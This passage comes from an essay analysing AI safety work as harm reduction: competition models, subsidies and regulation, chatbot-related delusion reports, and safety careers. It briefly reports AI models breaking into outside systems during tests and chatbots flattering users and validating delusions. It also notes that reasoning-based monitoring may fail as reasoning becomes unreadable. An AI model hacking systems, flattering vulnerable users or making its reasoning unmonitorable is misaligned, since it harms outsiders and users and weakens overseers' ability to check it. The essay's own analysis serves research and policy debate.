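A stripped-down version shows how the whole gain can disappear. It borrows the survival curve from Trammell's model of a single developer, exp(−*C*/*S*), where *C* is a developer's capability and *S* is the safety work available to everyone. Two developers compete for a prize worth 1. Each wins with a probability equal to its share of their combined capability, only the winner's system can cause a disaster, and a disaster leaves both with nothing. If the rival has chosen *C*′, a developer picks the *C* that maximises

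*C*/(*C* + *C*′) × exp(−*C*/*S*)

Raising *C* a little increases the first factor by a proportion 1/*C* − 1/(*C* + *C*′) and reduces the second by a proportion 1/*S*. Two identical developers end up with the same capability, so the first proportion becomes 1/(2*C*). Setting the two equal gives

*C* = *S*/2

The chance of survival is then exp(−1/2), or 0.61, however much safety work anyone has done, because doubling *S* leads both developers to double *C*. With four developers, *C* rises to three-quarters of *S*, and survival falls to 0.47. With two developers who each also count a disaster as a loss as large as the prize, *C* falls to *S*/4 and survival rises to 0.78, but doubling *S* still doesn't improve survival.

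The result is different once developers cannot usefully build anything more powerful. Modeling Cooperation calls this limit the performance boundary, and it works like the capability limit in Trammell's model. Suppose the boundary in the two-developer example is 3. Both developers reach it when *S* is 6, with survival still at 0.61. If *S* then doubles to 12, they cannot use the gain to increase capability, so survival rises to 0.78. A small safety improvement may therefore achieve nothing while a large one helps a lot. As with a single developer, safety work helps most when developers aren't limiting capability out of caution.

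In Modeling Cooperation's model, a safety breakthrough can make a disaster more likely, but only if the improvement works at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins. The group calls both assumptions "quite restrictive" and thinks the result is highly unlikely in practice. Competition is much more likely to cancel part of a safety gain, or at worst all of it.

The group also admits that its model leaves out one way competition can matter even at the boundary. A safety improvement may help researchers develop more powerful technology. For example, more reliable agents could speed up AI research. The boundary would then rise and developers would take some additional risk, though probably less than those who start far below it.

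### Helping the careful developer to win

If competition uses up safety gains, it may seem best to help the most careful developer pull ahead. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, tested this idea by modelling what happens when somebody sells one developer computing power at a discount. Each developer divides its computing power between performance and safety. The odds that it avoids a disaster are

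*s* = *A* × *X*^*α* × *p*^(−*θ*)

where *X* is the computing power it spends on safety, *p* is its performance, and *A* and *α* describe how much safety that spending buys. The last number, *θ*, represents the safety tax, meaning what a developer gives up in speed, performance or money to make a system safer. If *θ* is 1, doubling performance halves the odds of avoiding a disaster unless the developer spends more on safety. If *θ* is zero or negative, the tax has disappeared. Jensen and colleagues think this could happen where only safe products perform well in the market, and give the example of self-driving cars.

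The discount works as intended only under certain conditions. In the main version of the model, a safety-conscious developer is one that believes safety is expensive. If it thinks safety is far more expensive than its rival does, and only the winner of the race can cause a disaster, giving it the discount is safer than giving the same discount to its careless rival. But a discount for a developer that is only somewhat more careful than its rival often makes a disaster more likely than no discount would.

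When the careful developer gets cheaper computing power, the careless one may cut corners on safety to keep up, and the careful developer may not be able to make up for that. Jensen and colleagues also tried a second definition of carefulness, in which the careful developer expects to lose more from a disaster. Under many settings, giving the discount to the careless developer was then better, because it could relax once it had an advantage and the careful one would not sacrifice as much safety to catch up.

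A very large discount on computing power improves safety whichever developer receives it. The favoured developer gets so far ahead that its rivals cannot really compete, and it can spend its cheap computing power on safety. This depends on the prize for winning being fixed, because a developer that wants more capability for its own sake might keep racing even without close rivals. Jensen and colleagues checked their claims by solving the model for many sets of numbers, so these are regularities in a model rather than proven theorems.

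A safety engineer who joins the most careful developer gives it something like a discount. The comparison is imperfect because the developer can't turn a safeguard directly into performance as it can with computing power, although the engineer's work may free other staff to work on capability. The model's main encouraging result for such an engineer also requires that only the winner can cause a disaster. But AI models from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems during tests, so more than one developer can evidently do harm before the race ends.

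### When only careful developers pay

The opposite worry is that safety work slows down the developers who take it seriously. Suppose researchers show that additional safeguards are necessary, but no law requires them. Careful developers spend time and computing power on the safeguards and have to stop and fix their models when a test fails. Careless developers skip all this and take the lead. Their better models then attract more investment and help more in building the next models, which widens the gap. On this argument, strong safety research without regulation could leave the least careful developers with the most powerful systems.

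Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the rest of the industry may not adopt similar safety measures, leaving risks that its own precautions cannot remove, NDTV Profit reports. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company refused to make its models available for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In response, President Trump said in February that he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk.

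A federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals court upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The company told investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay or cancel purchases, or to demand extra protection in their contracts. Caution therefore put sales at risk, but the risk came from the government's reaction, not from a careless rival with a better product. The warning covers possible losses, so it doesn't show how many sales Anthropic has lost.

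Even a small slowdown from safeguards could matter in a close race. A developer whose safeguards make it 10 percent slower will be about two and a half months behind an otherwise identical rival after two years. An American developer's lead is likely to be a few months, and the delay could use up most of it.

A safeguard can be worthwhile even if it makes a careful developer lose its lead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful and a careless developer are equally likely to win. The risk of disaster is 10 percent if the careful one wins and 20 percent if the careless one does, so the overall risk is 15 percent. A new safeguard cuts the careful developer's risk to 5 percent but slows it down. If this raises the careless developer's chance of winning to 60 percent, the overall risk still falls, to 14 percent. If it raises that chance to 70 percent, the overall risk is 15.5 percent,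 higher than without the safeguard. The break-even point is about 67 percent, which would take a large loss of speed or a very close race.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that careful developers will fall steadily behind. The leading developers have had quite different attitudes to safety but have still produced similarly capable models. Restraint can also spread from one company to another, as it did with the promise to admit embedded evaluators. A rival with a comfortable lead may itself spend more on safety, as the favoured developer does in Jensen and colleagues' model when the discount is very large.

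Anthropic nevertheless seems to take the danger seriously. According to thezvi, it told investors that it would let evaluators in on its own, but that other measures to slow the frontier had to apply to the whole industry. It also claimed that it would lose to its rivals if it didn't use AI to improve AI. Its training delay shows that it will accept some disadvantage for the sake of safety even if its rivals don't, though perhaps not much.

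### Why both worries can be right

Developers may use safety gains to go faster, and safety measures may slow careful developers down. These two worries mostly apply to different kinds of work. Customers will pay for an agent that makes fewer mistakes, so developers have a commercial reason to adopt anything that makes their agents more reliable, whether or not they care about disasters. Reliability work can therefore speed up the race, but it is unlikely to leave careful developers behind, because their rivals have the same reason to do it.

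A developer pays a safety tax when it delays a training run or hires people to look for rare dangers, and much of the benefit goes to people who are not its customers. It also would not bear the full cost of a disaster. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophe caused by AI. Such a catastrophe could also cost more than the company is worth, leaving its victims to bear the rest. A developer that cares only about its own profits will therefore spend too little on preventing one.

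Some cases don't fit this division. The best example is chain of thought, the reasoning that models write out before they answer, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites as a design that improves both performance and safety. Monitoring this reasoning is a safeguard against rare and serious harm, so we would expect it to be a tax, but for a while developers got much of the benefit without one.

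Readable reasoning may not remain an advantage, as the harder-to-monitor reasoning of GPT-6 Astra suggests. If a model could perform better by reasoning in a form that people cannot read, a developer that insisted on readable reasoning would start to fall behind. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends measuring both the safety gain and the performance loss from safer designs on realistic tasks, which would at least show developers when this was happening. It also recommends improving the performance of the safer design, since a safeguard that sacrifices less performance is easier for a competitor to adopt.

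Some customers also want limits on what an agent can do. Many of the businesses that Pan and colleagues studied deliberately gave up capability to keep control. These businesses would have suffered from the agent's mistakes themselves, which gave them a reason to limit it that members of the public lack. Anthropic's training delay is another mixed case, since protecting the model's weights also kept the company's main asset from competitors.

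It is therefore better to ask who would suffer without the safeguard and whether the buyer can tell that it works. A safeguard will sell if it protects the buyer from a harm the buyer can see. A developer also has a reason to pay for one that protects its own property. If the benefit goes mainly to outsiders, or if buyers can't tell a good safeguard from a bad one, competition gives the developer a reason to do without it. Smokers in the 1970s, for example, wanted a safer cigarette but couldn't tell that the ones they were buying were no safer.

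### What common rules would change

A rule that applies to every developer imposes the safety tax on the careless ones too. But the details of the rule matter, as Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) found in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, which models an AI supply chain. One company creates a general-purpose AI system and makes it safe to some degree. A specialist, such as a medical software company, then adapts the system and can make it safer still. The two companies share the revenue from the final product, and a regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either or both.

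In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. The table shows what happens if the companies split the revenue equally.

| Rule | Creator adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Creator's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist's product must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
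| Creator's model must reach 0.5 and specialist's product 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The weak rule in the second row makes the product less safe than no rule would. The creator knows that the specialist must now reach 0.4 regardless, so it stops contributing. The specialist does only what the law requires, because doing more would cost it more than it would earn. Laufer and colleagues prove that in this version of the model, there is always some weak rule on the specialist alone that backfires, as long as both companies get a share of the revenue.

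The stronger rules in the third row double the product's safety and leave both companies better off. The companies could have agreed to this themselves, but neither could trust the other to keep the agreement. Once the creator has invested, the specialist earns more by doing less than it promised. A law removes that temptation, which Laufer and colleagues suggest may be why some companies ask for regulation.

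The model describes companies that work together on one product, so its results don't directly apply to rivals. This version also assumes that customers pay for safety. If a safeguard protected only outsiders, a law requiring it would normally reduce the companies' profits. A second version, in which customers pay for both performance and safety, also produces cases where weak rules backfire and stronger ones help everyone.

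The earlier example of two developers competing for a prize shows that rivals have a similar problem with trust. Without a law, each chooses a capability of *S*/2, survival is 0.61, and each has an expected payoff of 0.30. If a law limits both to *S*/4, each still has an even chance of winning, but survival rises to 0.78 and each developer's expected payoff rises to 0.39. Both would therefore vote for the law.

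Either developer could still do better by breaking the common limit. If one secretly raised its capability to about 0.39*S* while the other obeyed, it would win 61 percent of the time and have an expected payoff of 0.41. The honest developer's payoff would fall back to 0.30. The limit would therefore need inspectors who could detect a breach before the race ended, and a penalty larger than the small advantage from cheating.

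## Which safety work does the harm reduction argument still support?

The harm reduction argument supports some kinds of safety work much better than others. To tell them apart, it is useful to ask whom the work helps, whether it makes the system more capable, whether it makes a release or a new training run more likely, and how soon the developer could offset the gain by taking more risk. The table gives rough answers for six kinds of work. The last column is partly guesswork because nobody has measured how long developers take to respond.

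| Work | Who gets the help | More capability? | Release more likely? | How soon could the developer offset the gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securing model weights | The developer, and anyone a thief could harm | No | Yes, if poor security is holding up training | Weeks, when the next run starts |
| Safeguards against misuse | Mostly potential victims | No, sometimes less | Yes, if the developer was holding the model back | At once, by releasing that model |
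| Reliability training for agents | Customers and the developer, sometimes outsiders | Yes | Yes | Almost at once, by supervising agents less |
| Evaluations that inform decisions | Whoever decides, and outsiders if the developer acts on the result | No | Less likely after a bad result, more likely after a good one | At once after a good result |
| Incident reporting | Other developers, regulators and future victims | Very little | Usually less likely | Slowly, as each fault gets fixed |
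| Help for people who use AI products | Users and their families | No | Hardly | Slowly, if at all |

### Work on the models

Securing a model's weights protects outsiders because a thief is unlikely to run the model with the developer's safeguards. The work may also bring training forward, since finishing it will help end Anthropic's six-week delay. But the protection lasts as long as the weights are worth stealing, which should be much longer than six weeks, so the harm reduction argument still supports this work fairly clearly.

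Safeguards against misuse are harder to judge because their effect depends on whether the developer would release the model without them. If it would, a filter that blocks requests for help with a weapon makes the model less dangerous. But OpenAI's policy allows the company to deploy a model with "High" capability only if it has adequate safeguards. If OpenAI would otherwise have withheld the model, the filtered model should be compared with no model at all, and the filter may increase the danger by making the release possible.

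The harm reduction argument gives the least support to reliability training for agents. This training raises capability, and the developer can offset the safety gain by letting agents work longer without a person checking them. Developers would also do this work anyway because customers pay for reliability, so a safety worker who does it adds little. The exception is training agents not to harm outsiders, for example by breaking into other people's computers, provided that the developer keeps supervising the agents as closely as before.

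An evaluation changes what people know about a model without changing the model. It does the most good when the developer has agreed beforehand how to respond to a bad result. The main danger is false reassurance, since a cautious developer may decide to go ahead because a test missed a dangerous ability.

### Reports from the people harmed

Incident reports help other developers fix the same fault and help regulators know what to look for. Users, as well as companies, can supply them. Etienne Brisson, a Canadian business coach, began collecting accounts in 2025 after a relative became convinced that ChatGPT was sentient and spent three weeks in hospital against his will. In the first week, Brisson wrote to about 25 people on Reddit and got around ten replies, which included accounts of six deaths or hospitalisations, according to Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're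 finding support from each other* (2026). His organisation, the Human Line Project, then put a reporting form on its website.

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 of these reports, about half from people describing harm to themselves and half from relatives, partners and others. Clinicians judged that 102 described delusional beliefs, and that the chatbot had validated the beliefs in 50 of those. Of all 185 reports, more than half mentioned social isolation, a third mentioned a relationship breaking down, and four described a suicide.

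These figures don't show how common such harm is or whether the chatbots caused it. People chose to send in their stories, nobody verified them, and the clinicians agreed only moderately on which ones described delusions. Brisson also co-authored the study. Morrin and colleagues present it as an early warning and call for researchers to follow users over time.

Better reporting could also help trace harm to a change in the product. In most of the 86 reports that gave a date, the harm began between April and September 2025. That April, OpenAI admitted that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. It also let ChatGPT remember earlier conversations that month. Morrin and colleagues point out that the increase may simply reflect growing use. Reports that recorded the model version and arrived soon after the harm would make it easier to distinguish the effects of product changes from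 those of growing use.

### Help for people who use chatbots

Helping individual users most directly resembles needle exchange. The user chooses to talk to the chatbot and bears much of the harm, and the helper needn't work for the company that sells it. OpenAI estimates that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of mania or psychosis. That would be about 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users, though Michigan Public notes that reporters could not verify the estimate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites another OpenAI figure, that about 0.15 percent of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

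Some institutions already describe their advice to AI users as harm reduction. Syracuse University's *Safer Use of AI in Mental Health* has a list of "AI Harm Reduction Tips" that tells people to balance the time they spend with AI, check its answers and discuss their use with a therapist if they have one. Pennsylvania, whose paraphernalia law made Prevention Point illegal in 1991, now publishes advice for users of AI companions next to a photograph of women with a frame that reads "I support harm reduction". The state's *Guidance for Individuals Receiving Assistance and Services* suggests setting time limits, withholding financial details and calling or texting 988 in a crisis. It acknowledges that people use chatbots because they are lonely, ashamed or unable to get treatment, and it doesn't ask them to stop.

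Clinicians have begun to take the same approach. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* recommends "pragmatic harm reduction" for patients whose chatbot use may be contributing to psychosis, meaning limits on chatbot use, better sleep, less drug and alcohol use, and more support from other people. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026), a case report on a 19-year-old with psychosis who spent most evenings alone with an AI, lists "digital harm reduction" as a keyword. ChatGPT users quoted in *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (2026) give similar advice to worried friends and relatives. One warns that judging people makes them withdraw, and suggests helping them "use it more healthily".

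Syracuse advises against using AI for emotional support at all, and says AI is not appropriate for discussing suicidal thoughts. That may be sensible, but it gives little help to a student who will use AI for these purposes anyway, so the advice is less like a needle exchange than its title implies.

The Human Line Project also runs a support group with about 200 members. ChatGPT had convinced one founder, Toronto recruiter Allan Brooks, that his new mathematics could break encryption. Members keep an online chat going day and night and hold video meetings four times a week, according to The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain*. Like the Dutch drug users' union, the group relies on people with first-hand experience. But it tries to prevent relapse and, as Brooks told Futurism's *Reality Check*, to "break people out" of delusions, which makes it closer to Alcoholics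 Anonymous than to a needle exchange. Moderators say the group has pulled several people back from a breakdown, which is encouraging but self-reported.

The comparison with needle exchange has other limits. Research on chatbots and mental health is much less advanced than research on syringes, with small samples and no long-term studies. People who inject drugs also know they are doing it, whereas about 40 percent of the Human Line reports described a loss of insight. A person who believes a chatbot is alive may see no reason to look up safety tips. Brooks began to doubt his discoveries only when the officials he contacted ignored him, and he stopped believing in the discoveries after Google's Gemini chatbot told him they were impossible.

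A developer can also change a chatbot for all its users overnight, for better or worse, so advice to users is a poor substitute for fixing the product. Such advice does nothing about the dangers Quinn wants to reduce, which are agents that break into other companies' computers and AI that builds better AI.

### Choosing work that is hard to offset

For work on the AI systems themselves, Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* suggests choosing projects whose benefits a developer will find hard to offset by taking more risk. One rule is to prefer safety measures that the developer will take a long time to respond to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safeguard cuts the weekly danger by 40 percent, but the developer eventually responds with a more powerful system that raises the danger to 10 percent above its original level. Over a year, the safeguard still reduces total danger if the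 response takes more than about ten weeks.

Another rule is to make the next system safer without making a more dangerous one acceptable to release. Suppose a developer is about to release a system with a 4 percent chance of causing a serious accident, and is holding back a stronger one with a 20 percent chance because its limit is 10 percent. A technique that halves the danger of only the weaker system cuts the risk from 4 percent to 2. A technique that halves the danger of both is better engineering, but it lets the developer release the stronger system too, which raises the combined risk to nearly 12 percent.

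Trammell also prefers safety work that achieves more than people think it does, since developers respond to the danger they perceive. This is hard to plan, because developers have to know about a safety technique to use it. He adds that decision-makers who are content with life without AI may respond most strongly to work that makes greater capability safer, because they had been holding back the most.

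He qualifies this advice in several ways. The rules apply only if everything else is equal, and there are many other reasons to work on the most capable systems. If most safety researchers are already working on the next release, one more may only lead others to do less, whereas few people may be preparing for a system that is years away. The rules also assume that the only goal is to avoid catastrophe. He doesn't know whether risk compensation is large or small in AI, so he expects people who work in the field to have more precise ideas about what to do.

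The warning about neglected work is the most important, because following the rule about releases too strictly would leave the most dangerous systems with the fewest safeguards. If developers will build those systems whatever happens, somebody has to prepare for them. The rule is most useful when a developer is holding back a particular system and a particular technique would lead the developer to release it. People who don't want to risk prompting a release can work on evaluations or on laws that limit capability, though Trammell notes that these could backfire in other ways.

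### Taking a safety job at a developer

Many safety workers have to decide whether to join a company they think is dangerous. Joe Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) explains why Carlsmith, a philosopher and critic of the industry, chose to join one. He moved to Anthropic to help write the specification for the character and behaviour of its Claude models. He thought the work suited him, and he wanted to see first-hand the pressures he had been writing about. He admits that the work may not address the main danger, which could come from AI systems that ignore their specification.

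Carlsmith believes that Anthropic does more good than harm, though he is less sure of this than he would like to be. A leading developer can study the most advanced models, set a good example for the industry, share evidence of danger and support regulation. He thinks these benefits outweigh Anthropic's part in speeding up the race. He would also be willing to work at a company that did net harm if his own work there did good.

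Carlsmith doesn't endorse what the companies are doing. He puts the chance that the technology destroys humanity's future at 10% or more, and he thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. In his view, the medical and economic benefits don't justify building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) with today's knowledge of how to make it safe, and the only viable justification is that someone else would build it anyway. He supports international restraint to remove that justification, and thinks Anthropic may one day have to drop out of the race.

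In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated in 2024), the careers organisation 80,000 Hours favours jobs in safety research, information security and the design of safety policies. It warns that most jobs at frontier AI companies mainly speed up the development of dangerous AI. It accepts that safety research can do so too, and gives RLHF as an example, but guesses that a lot of alignment research still reduces risk overall.

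Remmelt (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, at the leading developers, gives four reasons to stay away:

- AI systems are becoming more complex and more connected faster than researchers can find general ways to contain them.
- Safety techniques help companies to build and sell better products, and research on a dangerous ability may inspire a colleague to develop it.
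- Competition changes what the companies want, so managers may tell a safety researcher to do work that the researcher never signed up for.
- A visible safety team helps a company to recruit idealistic staff, lobby politicians and attract customers.

One commenter replied that if a safety-minded person turns down the job, somebody less skilled and less concerned about safety will take it, and the company will use its safety team for publicity anyway. For this reason, the commenter thought even jobs improving AI capabilities were probably worth taking. 80,000 Hours also defended its recommendations in the comments, but its guide calls this replacement argument weak. A company usually offers a job to the person it expects to do it best, so the next candidate would probably get less done and, if the work is harmful, do less harm.

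Both points can be right, depending on how the next candidate differs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher would prevent 1 unit of harm through safety work and cause 2 units by helping the company go faster, for a net harm of 1. A replacement who got 80 percent as much done would prevent 0.8 units and cause 1.6, for a net harm of 0.8, so the researcher should turn the job down. But if the replacement helped the company just as much and prevented only 0.2 units, the net harm would be 1.8, and the researcher should take the job. The commenter's argument holds only if the replacement would be worse at safety in particular.

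Remmelt replied that treating the choice as one person's is a mistake. If organisations such as 80,000 Hours stopped recommending these jobs, he argued, a whole community would see that it might need to restrict the developers' work. He would rather see less talented people join the companies. Carlsmith, much like Karnofsky, answers part of this by saying that some developers would push ahead whatever the others did.

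The two sides disagree about different premises of the harm reduction argument:

- Remmelt denies the second premise, that the help lowers the harm, because he expects safety methods to fall behind. That alone would make the research useless rather than harmful. His claim of net harm depends on denying the third premise, that help does not enlarge the activity. He also denies the fourth, that the helper cannot stop it, if enough helpers act together.
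- Carlsmith accepts the first premise, that the activity will continue, as a description of the present but not as a permanent fact. He concedes part of Remmelt's point about the third, since he thinks Anthropic adds to the race, and relies on the benefits being larger. He also rejects the fifth premise, because the people at risk include everyone.
- 80,000 Hours denies the third premise for most jobs at a developer, but thinks it is close enough to the truth for jobs aimed directly at reducing risk.

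The third premise matters most here, and whether it holds depends on the job. Remmelt's case is convincing for someone whose job is to make agents more dependable, but much weaker for someone who would protect model weights or run tests that could stop a release. His fear that companies will move safety staff to other work is reasonable, although Anthropic's reassignments in 2026 moved people into safety work.

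The fourth premise may also become truer with time. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* tells employees of the leading developers that their influence "may disappear soon". It reports that OpenAI made commitments after staff objected to its political activities. If agents do more of a developer's research, the developer will depend less on its researchers and have less reason to listen to them.

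Staff can use that influence only if they remain willing to oppose their employer. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay asked why he was comfortable accepting shares in Anthropic, since his work might show that a model was unsafe to release. An Anthropic employee replied that shares had never seemed to affect their judgment, and that colleagues and social life influenced them much more. Another commenter pointed out that people don't notice everything that influences them. Carlsmith plans to arrange his finances so that he can afford to leave the company and to have his shares lose value.
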